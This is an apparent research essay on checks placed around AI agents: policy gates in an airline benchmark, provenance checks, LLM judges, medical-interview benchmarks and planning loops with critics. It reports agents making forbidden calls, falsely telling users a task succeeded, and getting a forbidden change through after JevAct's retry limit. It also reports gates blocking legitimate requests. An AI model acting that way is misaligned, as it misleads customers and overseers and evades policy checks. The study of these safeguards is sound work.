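An agent can fill in every argument of a tool call correctly and still make a call that the airline's policy forbids. In *Reason Less, Verify More*, Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026) studied this problem with the airline in τ²-bench, a test in which an agent serves a simulated customer and changes a database of bookings. The agent receives the policy as a written document, but the tools don't enforce most of it. The cancellation tool, for instance, checks that a reservation exists and then cancels it, even if the policy forbids the cancellation.

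These errors are hard to notice. When Reddy and colleagues ran the small model gpt-4o-mini, in 78% of its failures the database ended up in the wrong state and no tool returned an error. The agent may tell the customer that everything went well, and an operator reading the conversation would have no reason to check.

Their remedy is a deterministic gate that runs just before any call that would change the database. It is a function

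*g*(tool name, arguments, database state) → allow or reject.

The gate can read the database but not change it. If the gate rejects the call, the tool doesn't run, and the agent receives the reason instead of a result. Reddy and colleagues wrote four gates.

| Gate | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Cancellation | Cancelling a reservation when the rules on fare, timing, insurance and flights already taken don't allow it |
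| Baggage | Charging wrongly for free bags, or removing bags against the policy |
| Passenger count | Changing the number of passengers on a reservation |
| Read before write | Changing a record that the agent hasn't read in the current session |

The cancellation, baggage and passenger gates are consistency checks. The read-before-write gate is closer to a sufficiency check, because it stops an agent from acting on a record it hasn't read. None of the four would catch the invented travel date of 14 May, because they don't check where a date came from.

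### One blocked cancellation

In one τ²-bench task, the customer gives false information about timing to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. *Think Before You Act*, a 2026 study of another gate for the same airline, lists the conditions for cancelling. The customer must not have flown any part of the trip, and at least one of four things must be true: the customer booked within the last 24 hours, the airline cancelled the flight, the ticket is in business class, or the customer's insurance covers the reason for cancelling.

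With some invented details, the gate would work as follows.

1. The customer says, "I booked this morning and need to cancel."
2. The agent believes this and writes a cancellation call with the correct reservation number.
3. Before the call runs, the gate looks up the reservation. The customer booked it 13 days ago in economy class, without insurance, and the flight is still scheduled.
4. None of the four conditions holds, so the gate rejects the call and returns the reason to the agent.
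5. The agent can now explain to the customer why it can't cancel the reservation.

With the gates, gpt-4o-mini and the larger gpt-4.1 handled this task correctly in all 16 attempts in each configuration. Without the gates, they succeeded at most once in 16 attempts. A better-worded policy would probably not have helped, because the agent was wrong about the booking, not the rule.

The gate works only if the true booking time is in the database. It would be harder to apply to a customer who has insurance and claims to be ill, because the airline's records show the insurance but can't show whether the customer is ill. Someone has to accept the claim or ask for evidence.

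### Success with and without the gates

Reddy and colleagues ran all 50 airline tasks several times with each model. The table shows the percentage of attempts that ended successfully.

| Model | Attempts in each condition | Without gates | With gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-4o-mini | 250 | 29.6 | 42.0 |
| gpt-4o-mini, replication | 750 | 30.8 | 43.1 |
| gpt-5.2 | 250 | 61.2 | 71.6 |

The replication makes it unlikely that the gain with gpt-4o-mini was luck, but it used the same 50 tasks, so it doesn't show how well the gates would work on new ones. Reddy and colleagues haven't replicated the result for gpt-5.2, and the 95% confidence interval for its gain runs from 0.4 to 20.8 points. The evidence is stronger that gpt-5.2 still tried to make calls that broke the rules, since the gates rejected at least one call in 43 of its 250 attempts.

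The gates also made gpt-4o-mini more reliable, raising the share of tasks it completed in all five attempts from 8% to 26%. The improvement came mostly from the 26 tasks in which a gate rejected something, where the success rate rose from 13.8% to 33.1%. On the other 24 tasks it rose by 5 percentage points, which could be chance.

Reddy and colleagues didn't test whether a firmer prompt would have done as well, though in several earlier cases a plain instruction achieved much of what a more elaborate method did. The rejection message may also help in its own right, because the agent learns from it which rule applies.

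### When the gates were right

Blocking legitimate requests is another form of over-abstention. Reddy and colleagues therefore compared every blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution. They counted a block as a mistake if the reference solution makes the blocked change, and as correct if it doesn't. The audit covers the four gates and a fifth, for basic economy tickets, that they considered but left out. The last column shows how success changed when they removed one gate from the set of five.

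| Gate | Blocks | Correct | Precision | Success after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 |
| Read before write | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 |
| Passenger count | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 |

The cancellation gate made no mistakes, but its 161 blocks aren't independent tests, because an agent can repeat the same forbidden call many times. The baggage gate was wrong in 40 of 42 blocks. Its code is also deterministic, so it will make the same mistakes until someone corrects the rule.

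I think the audit's scoring is a little harsh on the read-before-write gate. It counts a block as a mistake if the blocked change turned out to be right, but this gate exists to make the agent read the record first. If the agent then reads the record and repeats the call, the gate has worked as intended and added one extra step.

Reddy and colleagues conclude that the cancellation gate accounts for almost the whole improvement. It is the only gate whose removal lowered success, but removing it lowered success by just 2 points, while the four gates together raised it by 12. The audit shows that the gate blocks the right calls, but not how much of the gain comes from those blocks.

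### After a rejection

Blocking a wrong action doesn't ensure that the model finds the right one. In one task, a gate repeatedly blocked gpt-4o-mini, which didn't find a permitted alternative and failed all five attempts. The database was safe, but a real customer would still have been waiting for help. Even with the gates, the model failed 58% of all attempts.

The gates are also *fail-open*: if a gate's code crashes, the call goes ahead. Reddy and colleagues chose this so that a bug in a gate wouldn't block legitimate requests. The drawback is that a crashed gate can't stop a bad call. That may be acceptable for a baggage change, which staff can reverse, but for a payment or a non-refundable ticket it would be safer to stop and call a person.

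Gates add little where tools already enforce their own rules. In the τ²-bench shop, the tool for cancelling an order returns an error if the order isn't pending. On eight tasks from the shop, the agent succeeded in 40 of 64 attempts without gates and 37 of 64 with them. The difference could be due to chance, and Reddy and colleagues trace most of it to a bug that blocked corrected calls the tool would have accepted. On another benchmark, a gate that checked whether the called tool existed rejected nothing in 200 conversations. The simplest fix for the airline would therefore be to put the cancellation rule inside the cancellation tool. A separate gate is useful when the agent's developer can't change the tool.

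### An assistant that may copy identifiers but not invent them

A system needs a provenance check to catch an invented value. In *From Natural Language Policies to Executable Obligations*, Bouchekir, Safin and Bueno Momcilovic (2026) built one into an in-car assistant. Before the assistant can set a route to a place, for example, code checks that the place's identifier appears in the results of earlier tool calls. If it doesn't, the code blocks the routing call.

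The check is one of 25 deterministic gates. Another compares what the assistant tells the driver with what it did. If the assistant says "I have closed all windows" but made no call to close them, the reply goes back for revision. A third requires the assistant to check the car's state before acting. The car's policy requires the assistant to close any window that is more than 20% open when it turns on the air conditioning, so it has to read the window positions first. If the driver's window is 25% open and the passenger's is fully open, the code works out the two calls that will close them and passes these to the assistant.

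Bouchekir and colleagues tested the system on CAR-bench. According to *TRACE* (2026), which also uses it, the benchmark gives the assistant 58 tools and 19 policies. In some tasks, the testers remove a tool, an argument or a result, and the assistant has to admit that it can't do what the driver wants. The results below, in percentages, are from 30 hidden tasks run with Claude Opus 4.8.

| System | Single attempt | At least one of three | All three |
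|---|---|---|---|
| Organizers' baseline | 60.0 | 66.7 | 50.0 |
| With the gates | 66.7 | 80.0 | 53.3 |
| With the gates: something removed | 90.0 | 100.0 | 70.0 |
| With the gates: ambiguous request | 50.0 | 80.0 | 40.0 |

The gain in tasks solved all three times is one task out of 30. The system did best when something was missing and worst on ambiguous requests, but each of those categories has only ten tasks, and there are no matching baseline figures to show how much the gates contributed. With the gates, an attempt used 362,000 tokens, compared with 82,000 for the baseline, and each turn took 19 seconds instead of 3, which is a long wait for a driver.

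Bouchekir and colleagues explain how the categories differ. Code can check whether an identifier appeared earlier, and whether the assistant asked a question and the driver said yes, but it can't determine whether the assistant should have asked.

### Which values need a source

A provenance check has to exempt some arguments. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) gives the example of an email, where the recipient's address should come from the user or an earlier result, but the agent is supposed to write the message itself. If the check required a source for every argument, it would block every email.

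Values can also be correct without being exact copies, like a date that the model works out from "next Friday". A language model can judge each argument to handle these cases, but *Judges Follow the Reference* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that such judges can reject correct values when the text they check against is cut short. Ma, Wang and colleagues tested seven judges, each set to accept 80% of correct values overall. Systems often shorten long tool results to save space, so the judges saw only the first 1,000 characters of each. In one case, an agent correctly copied a car's identifier from a list of rental cars, but the identifier appeared after the cutoff. All four judges reported for that case rejected it. On the benchmark that case came from, the judges' acceptance rate was 56 to 81 percentage points lower for correct values that had been cut off than for correct values they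 could see.

In a controlled version, Ma and colleagues hid the source of the right value and left a wrong value visible. Four judges preferred the right value in only 27 to 40% of comparisons. When three of them received the full text, they separated right values from wrong ones almost perfectly, with an AUROC above 0.98. The judges evidently accept a value as correct when it matches text they can see.

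That habit also leads them to accept wrong values. Ma and colleagues showed the judges 59 wrong arguments, each with the passages from the conversation's history that contained it. Three of the four judges accepted between 28 and 49 of them, while the largest accepted only 2. This is the mistake of accepting 14 May because it appears in a list of flights. A code-based check of the full history, like the one in the car, avoids the problem of shortened text but can still make this mistake, because an identifier for the wrong destination passes if an earlier search returned it.

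To fix this, Ma and colleagues have a separate model read the full history and write down the expected value before it receives the agent's proposal. With that note, the four judges reached an AUROC of 0.98 or higher on the controlled test. For the traveller's booking, the separate model should write that no date is available, though it could also invent one.

### Hiding what can't be done

A developer can also act before the agent proposes anything. Wix, a company that hosts websites, removes actions from its customer-service assistant's list when they can't succeed. *Don't Offer What Can't Be Done* (Ashkenazi, Kloz and Ulianchenko, 2026) describes a customer who wants to connect a web domain. The procedure will stop if the site already has a domain, if the customer is on a free plan, or if the customer doesn't own the site. Code checks these conditions first and includes the action in the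 model's list only if none applies.

The gate checks the same conditions that would make the procedure stop halfway, so it doesn't have to predict anything. As long as both use the same rules and up-to-date account data, any action the gate hides would have failed. But an action that stays on the list can still fail for another reason, or may not be what the customer wants.

Over about a month in 2026, Wix's assistant received 756,641 messages, of which 174,927 were about domains. For each of these, the gate checked ten possible actions and removed 59.4% of them. To test the gate's effect, Ashkenazi and colleagues replayed 1,000 conversations with all ten actions visible. In 78 of them, the model chose an action that the gate would have hidden. They had picked conversations in which at least one relevant action was impossible, so the rate across all conversations would be lower. The replay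 recorded only the model's choices, not what happened to customers.

Rejecting a call gives the agent a reason it can pass on to the customer, such as being on the free plan. If the action is hidden instead, the agent may not know that an upgrade would solve the problem. The share order also shows that a model may call a tool that isn't on its list, so Wix's approach still needs a check when the call arrives. Ashkenazi and colleagues themselves say that hiding an action can't replace that check.

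### A gate that tells the agent to ask

The gate in *Think Before You Act*, called JevAct, combines code with a language model's judgement. A model first converts the airline's policy into code and a list of yes-or-no questions. For a cancellation, these include whether the customer asked to cancel and whether they confirmed the details. When the agent proposes a change, the code checks the records, and a second model, Kev, answers the questions about the conversation. Kev returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text. An answer counts as "no" only if Kev gives "yes" a probability of 5% or less.

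If a check fails, the agent receives the reasons and an instruction to correct the call, ask the user for missing information, or explain why it can't fulfil the request. The agent gets two chances to revise, after which its next proposal goes through unchecked. This limit prevents the agent from getting stuck in a loop, as gpt-4o-mini did, but it also means that an agent that keeps proposing a forbidden change will eventually be able to make it.

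The table shows the percentage of the 50 airline tasks that six models solved in all three attempts.

| Model | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36 | 46 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 72 | 76 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 48 | 44 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 42 | 50 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 74 | 76 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 68 | 66 |

One task is worth 2 points, so most of these changes are small. A breakdown for GPT-4.1, with one attempt per task, suggests that the code accounted for most of the improvement. The model succeeded on 50% of tasks without a gate, 57% with only Kev's questions, 68% with only the code and 72% with both. Sending every change back once, whether or not anything was wrong with it, left success at 50%. For gpt-oss-120b, however, doing this helped as much as the full gate, so that model may have benefited mainly from a second try.

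The gains were larger in a test of telephone support, where the usual failure is to give up too early. There the gate stops an agent from handing the customer over to a person while required steps remain open. One step, turning on roaming, is needed only if the customer is abroad, a fact the customer may not mention. An early version of the checklist treated the step as settled if the customer hadn't mentioned travelling, but the final version has the agent ask. All eight models tested improved. The share of tasks that Claude Opus 4.6 solved in all three attempts rose from 39.5% to 80.7%, and the share for the newer Opus 5.5 rose from 74.6% to 82.5%. But the improvement disappeared when the researchers used a different model to play the customer, so it may depend on how the simulated customer behaves.

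### What a passed check establishes

A deterministic gate can guarantee that a particular forbidden change will not happen, but it covers only the conditions that someone has written down. The guarantee holds if the rule is correct, the records are up to date, the gate's code runs without crashing, and the agent has no other way to make the change. It then holds however badly the model reasons and however persuasive the customer is, which training and prompting cannot ensure.

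An action can satisfy all of those conditions and still be wrong. *Think Before You Act* counted 101 incorrect changes in a set of 260 proposed airline changes, and 42 of the 101 passed all of the gate's checks. The checks cover the airline's policy but not what the customer wanted. If a customer has two reservations that can both be cancelled, a gate of this kind may let the agent cancel the wrong one.

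Completing a task doesn't show that the agent followed the rules. The τ²-bench policy requires the customer's explicit consent before every change to the database, but the benchmark doesn't score this. Zhao and colleagues checked it separately. Qwen3-14B obtained consent for 28.8% of its airline changes, although 36.4% of its changes were part of successful attempts. GPT-5.4 obtained consent every time.

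The gate also doesn't change the model. If gpt-4o-mini proposes a forbidden cancellation and the gate blocks it, the model will be just as likely to propose one for the next customer. A run without violations could come from an agent that follows the policy on its own or from one whose calls the gate rejected a dozen times, and telling which requires the log of rejected calls.

A consent check has the same limit. A developer could block the Denver booking until the traveller says yes. But suppose the agent fills in 14 May, finds the 310-dollar flight and asks, "I found a flight under 400 dollars. Shall I book it?" If the traveller says yes, the check passes even though the traveller hasn't chosen a date.

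## Medical interviews: forming hypotheses in order to know what to ask

A doctor can't list the necessary facts in advance, as an airline can for a booking, because the facts that matter depend on what might be wrong with the patient. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a 35-year-old with arm pain. The model asks where the pain is worst, and the patient says the hand. It asks whether the fingers change colour in the cold, and the patient says no. It then asks whether a finger clicks or catches painfully when it bends, and the patient says yes. The model concludes that this is probably trigger finger, in which a tendon catches as the finger moves.

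The question about cold makes sense only because the model is considering Raynaud's, a condition in which blood vessels in the fingers narrow in the cold. If a gate barred the model from considering any diagnosis until it had every required fact, the model would have no reason to ask about cold fingers rather than something unrelated, and the gate could not determine when the facts were complete.

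### What a question is worth

Suppose that trigger finger and Raynaud's are equally likely, and that clicking occurs in 90% of patients with trigger finger and 10% of patients with Raynaud's. (These percentages are invented.) The uncertainty between two diagnoses, in bits, is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*),

where *p* is the probability of one of them. It is 1 bit when *p* is 0.5 and 0 when the doctor is certain. If the patient reports clicking, the probability of trigger finger rises to 0.9, and if not, it falls to 0.1. Either way, the remaining uncertainty is *H*(0.9), or 0.47 bits, so the question removes 0.53 bits. A symptom that occurs in 60% of one group and 40% of the other leaves 0.97 bits and removes only 0.03.

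Nobody can calculate either number without the two diagnoses. The value of the question also depends on which diagnoses the doctor is considering and how likely each one is. If the doctor is already 99% sure of trigger finger, asking about clicking reduces the uncertainty by only about 0.02 bits on average. If the alternative is a third condition that causes clicking as often as trigger finger does, asking about clicking doesn't reduce the uncertainty at all.

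Even ignoring the burden of asking, a question's value depends on more than how many bits of uncertainty it removes. A question that distinguishes between two diseases with the same treatment may not help the patient, but one that rules out a rare but fatal disease can be worth asking even if it removes little uncertainty.

### Models that may ask but rarely do

*MediQ* (Li, Balachandran and colleagues, 2024) turns medical exam questions into interviews. The model being tested sees the patient's age, sex and main complaint, along with a multiple-choice question such as which treatment is best. At each turn it can ask the patient a question or choose an answer. A second model, which has the full record, plays the patient.

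The simulated patient can also make things up. Li and colleagues tried three versions, all using GPT-3.5. When the patient simply answered from the record, the record supported 55.9% of its statements. An instruction to use only the record raised that share to 62.8%. For the third version, they split the record into single facts and had the patient reply by selecting from them, which raised the share to 89.1%. They used this version for the interviews.

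The table shows the percentage of correct answers on the larger of the two sets of cases. "Best method" is the most successful of several ways to decide when to ask.

| Model | Full record | First facts only, no questions | Free to ask | Best method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 84.7 | 58.5 | 55.1 | 60.9 |
| GPT-3.5 | 55.8 | 45.6 | 42.2 | 50.2 |

Simply telling models they could ask questions made them less accurate, and in most cases they asked none. Across all the models and both sets, accuracy fell by an average of 11.3% in relative terms, compared with answering from the same initial facts. For both models in the table, the fall was 3.4 percentage points.

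When the models did ask questions, they used the replies badly. Li and colleagues removed the repeated questions from GPT-3.5's interviews and rewrote the rest as a paragraph. The model's accuracy rose by 5.7 points, to slightly above its score without questions. Similarly, restating the user's messages helped every model in Kamiński and colleagues' conversations about muffins and programs.

The best method separates deciding whether to ask a question from writing it. The model first writes down its reasons for being confident or not, then rates its confidence on a five-point scale. It does this three times and asks a question if the average rating is below a threshold. The written reasons then go to the step that composes the question. In one example, the model noted that the patient had said nothing about liver disease, then asked about yellow skin, abdominal pain and dark urine. Writing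 out reasons improved the questions but did little to improve their timing.

Li and colleagues report that this method beat the "free to ask" version by 22.3% and closed 51.2% of the gap to the full record, though the GPT-3.5 figures in their table work out to 19% and 45%. With Llama 3 70B, a stronger model, the method closes only 9% of the gap. The reported improvement may therefore not carry over to better models, which have more to gain from the missing facts.

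A correct answer on *MediQ* also doesn't show that a model interviewed well, because it may have guessed. When Huang and colleagues gave a newer model, Qwen3-30B, only the first facts and didn't let it ask anything, it still answered 58 to 69% of the benchmark's questions correctly, compared with 86 to 91% with the full record. *ALFA* (2025) uses *MediQ* in a more controlled way. It trains only the part of the system that writes questions and doesn't change the parts that decide when to ask and what to answer.

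### Choosing the one necessary question

Testing only how well a model chooses its question requires problems where the missing fact is beyond dispute. *QuestBench* (Li, Kim and Wang, 2025) creates them by withholding exactly one necessary fact from logic puzzles, planning problems and school maths problems. In a simple example, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the model is asked how many she has now. It must choose whether to ask how many she had at first, ask how many she ate, or ask nothing.

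OpenAI's o1-preview chose correctly in 91.3% of the school problems, but in 49.9% of the logic puzzles and 42.3% of the planning problems. An experimental Gemini 2.0 model had the best result on planning, 47.3%. These models date from 2024 or early 2025.

The Gemini model could solve a complete version of every logic puzzle, yet it chose the right question in only 37.4% of them, so weak reasoning doesn't explain the logic results. Recognizing that something is missing was also nearly unrelated to knowing what it is in logic (correlation 0.09) and planning (0.11), though the correlation was somewhat higher for maths.

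An ordinary search program did far better, finding the right question in 99.8% of the logic puzzles and 93.9% of the planning problems by working through the rules to a depth of ten steps. Code can therefore choose the question when somebody has written down all the rules connecting the facts to the answer. Nobody has done that for medicine as a whole, so a model has to supply the candidate diagnoses and the findings to expect from each.

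### How much is missing

A patient usually leaves out more than one fact. Huang and colleagues, most of them in Marinka Zitnik's laboratory at Harvard, extended *QuestBench* to problems with up to four missing facts. Their 5,251 problems cover maths, logic, gene regulation, clinical guidelines and the game Twenty Questions. They define *k* as the smallest number of facts that will always settle the answer. Suppose Alice is pleasant exactly when she is both smart and calm, and the problem leaves out both facts. Then *k* is 2, although a model that learns she isn't smart can stop after one question.

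They gave models three tasks:

- Say how many facts are missing.
- Name the smallest set of facts that would settle the answer.
- Ask for one fact at a time, and answer when the information is sufficient.

On the logic problems, models said that nothing was missing in only 0.6% of cases. A model that called every problem incomplete would do even better on that measure, so errors in counting the missing facts are more informative. When two or more facts were missing, models gave the right number less than half the time. When exactly two were missing, they guessed too low more than four times as often as too high.

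Naming the missing facts was even harder. No model named exactly the right set in more than 40% of problems with two facts missing, or more than 20% with three. Telling the models how many facts to look for helped only a little.

In the third task, Huang and colleagues measured whether a model had obtained enough facts to settle the answer, regardless of what it then answered. This measure gives no credit for lucky guesses, which inflate scores on *MediQ*. Models often stopped asking too soon, even though the prompt for the logic problems told them that the initial facts were insufficient and that they must ask. In longer conversations, the probes trained on single questions also failed at judging when to stop.

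Models usually recovered from a poor first question if their second question found a needed fact. For 12 of 14 models, such interviews ended with sufficient information almost as often as those that started well, within 5 percentage points. Models also tended to do better when they spread the same number of questions over several turns than when they asked them all at once. This supports forming hypotheses early and revising them, since each answer changes which question is worth asking next.

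For the medical problems, Huang and colleagues used decision trees from guidelines and textbooks. With pelvic pain, for example, the doctor first has to establish whether it is acute or chronic, because that determines which examination comes next. Models reached the right recommendation more often when they asked questions in the proper order, even among interviews that covered every necessary fact. Because the models chose the order themselves, some of that difference may arise from their following the proper order more often in easier cases.

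A model can ask good questions and still reach the wrong diagnosis. When Huang and colleagues gave several models the same questions and answers from a finished game of Twenty Questions, the stronger models identified the object more reliably. Most models also narrowed the possibilities quickly at first, then struggled to separate the last few similar candidates. A doctor faces the same problem when two diseases share most of their symptoms.

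### Recognizing a useful fact too late

A model might ask poor questions because it doesn't know which findings matter. Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, tested this with 181 cases that GPT-5.5 could diagnose from the complete record. In one condition, the model requested facts one at a time. In the other, it saw the whole case, without the official diagnosis, and picked the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model then diagnosed the case from those facts alone.

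| Number of requests or chosen facts | Correct with facts requested in advance | Correct with facts chosen in hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18.8% | 55.8% |
| 3 | 33.1% | 73.5% |
| 6 | 42.0% | 75.7% |
| 12 | 52.5% | 77.3% |

Only 58.7% of requests yielded a new fact, while 25.3% repeated one the model already had and 16.0% matched nothing in the record. Three requests therefore yielded about two facts on average. When Ling cut the hindsight selection to the same number of facts, the hindsight selection still led by 63.0% to 33.1%, so most of the gap came from which facts the model obtained, not how many. In 64.6% of cases, the model made six requests without obtaining the fact it ranked first in hindsight.

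Ling also replaced free-form questions with a fixed menu of facts whose values were hidden. After three requests, accuracy was 31.7% both with and without the menu. The menu didn't help because the model still had to know which fact to request. By contrast, a checklist helped a great deal with the Colorado claims, probably because every item on it came from a legal requirement that the claim had to meet.

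The hindsight score is too high a standard for any real interview, though. Someone who has seen the whole case can choose the scan that revealed a tumour and skip the three that were normal, but a doctor has to order tests before knowing the results. Ling treats the score as a reference point, not a usable method. The score shows that the model can recognize a decisive finding, but even a perfect interviewer would not close all of the 40-point gap after three requests.

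### Lists of possible diagnoses

Doctors call a list of candidate diagnoses a *differential diagnosis*. *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks* (Rao, Esmail and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models can produce one. The researchers gave 29 cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work, to 21 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, DeepSeek and xAI. The newest models were from late 2025, including Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3.0 Pro. The researchers revealed each case in stages, asking first for a differential, then for tests, a final diagnosis and a treatment plan. They ran every case three times.

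The models did best on the final diagnosis and worst on the differential diagnosis, where the failure rate often exceeded 80% (TechTarget, *LLMs struggle with clinical reasoning, study finds*).

That description is too harsh, because Rao and colleagues counted every answer that wasn't fully correct as a failure. A differential failed if it omitted any correct option, and equally if it included any incorrect one. If a question offered eight possible diagnoses and a model judged each one correctly 80% of the time, independently of the others, it would get the whole list right only 17% of the time (0.8⁸), a failure rate of 83%. Overall accuracy, across all types of question, was between 81% and 90%.

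Rao and colleagues conclude that models settle too early on single answers, while clinicians preserve uncertainty. The failure rates can't establish this, because a model that listed too many diagnoses would also fail. The study also had no clinicians for comparison, and the researchers left optional reasoning settings off. The models didn't have to ask for information either, because they received the next stage of the case whatever they wrote. Still, on the more forgiving measure of accuracy, the models did worst on the differential diagnosis, scoring about 20 percentage points lower than on the final diagnosis. That matters for interviews, because a model is unlikely to ask about a disease that isn't on its list.

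### Holding, stating and acting on a diagnosis

A model can use a suspected diagnosis to choose its next question, mention it as a possibility, or act on it by prescribing a drug or sending the patient home. A gate should treat these three uses differently.

A model needs a hypothesis to choose a sensible question, so holding one doesn't require a gate. The main danger is *anchoring*, or sticking to the first idea, which *MeDxAgent* (2026) cites as a known failure of models in diagnosis. If a model is certain of one diagnosis, the formula above gives every question a value of zero bits. The remedy is to hold more hypotheses. The system in *MeDxAgent* considers several competing diagnoses while it questions the patient and commits to one afterwards. *MedConsultBench* (2026) tested 19 models that could ask up to 20 questions before giving a ranked list of diagnoses, and found less premature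 commitment in models that reason at length.

Stating a hypothesis is riskier, and the risk depends largely on who hears it. Another doctor can easily correct a stated assumption such as "This could be Raynaud's or trigger finger." A patient with chest pain who hears "this is probably indigestion" may go home, so the statement can do the same harm as an action. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (2025) describes a system, g-AMIE, that interviews the patient but must not give individual medical advice. It then drafts a note and a message to the patient, which a doctor can edit. g-AMIE may have broken the rule in a few consultations, but only once in each, while primary care doctors working under the same rule often gave several pieces of advice.

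A gate should block the model from acting until it is ready. The simplest design would let the model decide when that is, but *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (Yang and Wu, 2026) found that this works poorly. Yang and Wu revealed 25, 50, 75 or 100% of the evidence about each of 50 synthetic patients, which made 200 test cases. In each case, a model could give a diagnosis, ask for one more fact, or pass the case to a clinician, but it wasn't told how much evidence remained. Qwen 3.8 27B, Gemini 3.7 Flash and GPT 5.6 Terra all chose the same action in only 63 of the 200 cases. Even when Qwen had all the evidence, it asked for more half the time.

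Yang and Wu then compared Qwen's choices with those it made when it could only diagnose or abstain.

| Outcome in 200 cases | Diagnose or abstain | Diagnose, ask or pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Correct diagnosis | 105 | 78 |
| Wrong diagnosis | 32 | 30 |
| No diagnosis | 63 | 92 |

With the option to ask, Qwen avoided 14 of its 32 wrong diagnoses but made 12 new ones in other cases. It also lost 43 of its 105 correct diagnoses and gained fewer new ones elsewhere. Choosing its own questions may have made Qwen more likely to give a diagnosis without making it more accurate. It gave a diagnosis 67.6% of the time after a fact it had chosen and 57.1% of the time after a random one, though that difference could be chance. Its diagnoses were right about 65% of the time after a chosen fact and 67% after a random one.

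A better gate would check the facts that a particular action requires. Nobody can list every fact that might bear on a diagnosis, but the list for prescribing penicillin is short and starts with whether the patient is allergic to it. Ordinary code can run a sufficiency check on that list and a provenance check on the answers. These checks don't depend on how the model reached its diagnosis, and they don't limit which hypotheses it can form or ask about.

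The strictness should also depend on the action. Ordering a blood test also means acting on a hypothesis, but the test is often how the doctor finds the missing fact, so blocking it would bring back the original problem. An operation should require far more checks. In an emergency, waiting can be more dangerous than acting. A doctor who suspects a severe allergic reaction gives adrenaline before taking a full history, and a gate that required a complete form first would delay the treatment. In such cases, if the record is incomplete, the system should call a clinician immediately instead of asking more questions.

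## Planning and coding: free proposals followed by strict checks

Just as a doctor needs a hypothesis before asking a useful question, a planner or programmer often needs a draft before anyone can identify its flaws. Because software can check a finished plan or program, researchers can measure whether a constraint helps more when it is applied after the model has proposed something or to each word as the model writes.

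### A model that guesses and a program that checks

In planning research, a *plan* is a sequence of actions that leads from a starting state to a goal. In Blocksworld, a standard test, a robot arm rearranges stacks of blocks and can lift only a block with nothing on top of it. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) reported that on average about 12% of GPT-4's plans ran without errors and reached the goal. The paper argued that language models can't plan reliably but are good at suggesting plans, and proposed a loop called LLM-Modulo.

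1. The model receives the problem and proposes a plan.
2. A translation step, which a model can also do, puts the plan into the form each checker needs.
3. The checkers, called *critics*, examine it. Hard critics test correctness. One of them, VAL, is a program that verifies plans against a formal model of the problem. Soft critics judge matters such as style and may be language models.
4. A controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
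5. The loop ends when every hard critic accepts the plan or the attempts run out.

The model can propose any plan. The guarantee comes entirely from the critics, and the model affects only how often the loop finds an acceptable plan. With VAL as the critic and up to 15 rounds, success reached 82% in Blocksworld and 70% in a delivery problem. It was only about 10% in Mystery Blocksworld, which is Blocksworld with its actions and objects renamed, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan. Having the model act as its own critic doesn't work. When GPT-4 checked its own solutions to map-colouring puzzles, it did worse than with no checking because it rejected correct solutions.

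*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks with up to ten rounds. The table shows the percentage solved without and with the critics.

| Task | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|
| Travel plans with flights, hotels and meals | 8.3 → 23.9 | 4.4 → 25.0 |
| Routes through several cities | 3.4 → 40.0 | 39.4 → 47.0 |
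| Meeting friends around a city | 49.1 → 59.8 | 57.1 → 69.5 |
| Finding a free slot in several calendars | 56.1 → 83.3 | 72.9 → 88.8 |

The critics here were the benchmarks' own grading code, so the model had up to ten attempts, with feedback from that code after each. A deployed system would need someone to write equally good critics, although GPT-4-Turbo produced usable ones after small corrections. The feedback helped less than the number of attempts might suggest. If Claude's ten attempts at a route were independent, each with a 39.4% chance of success, it would solve more than 99% of the tasks. It solved 47%, so it mostly kept failing on the same ones. GPT-4o's large gain on that task may partly reflect corrected formatting, since it initially scored below the smaller GPT-4o mini and the first critic checks only the format.

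With the same critics, the loop also solves more problems when the proposals are better. In an earlier case study on the travel task, *Robust Planning with LLM-Modulo Framework* (2024), it solved 20.6% of the problems with GPT-4-Turbo and 5% with GPT-3.5-Turbo.

### What newer models changed

Language models can now plan, contrary to older results. Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) wrote 360 new tasks in eight domains for *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*. The benchmark behind the older results uses at most five blocks and plans of up to 16 steps, while theirs uses up to 477 blocks. In the current version of the study, Gemini 3.1 Pro solves 245 tasks and the best conventional planning program solves 234. When every name is replaced by a random string, Gemini still solves 231, while GPT-5 drops from 205 to 152. GPT-3.5 solves none.

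*End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (2025) reports that Gemini 3 Flash averaged about 97% by itself on the older benchmark, which includes Mystery Blocksworld. Adding a pipeline of agents that work in a formal planning language changed that average by 0.1 points. The same pipeline raised the smaller GPT-5-mini from 76.6% to 91.6%.

This removes one argument for the loop, but plans still need to be checked. Gemini 3.1 Pro failed on 115 of the 360 tasks, and a user can't spot an impossible step by reading through a plan with several hundred steps. Corrêa and colleagues ran every plan through VAL and discarded those that failed. The computation required is still an objection to using a language model at all, since conventional planners typically solve such tasks within seconds on one processor core. Kambhampati and colleagues concede this, but they answer that conventional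 planners accept only problems written in a restricted formal language, while a model can propose a plan for almost anything.

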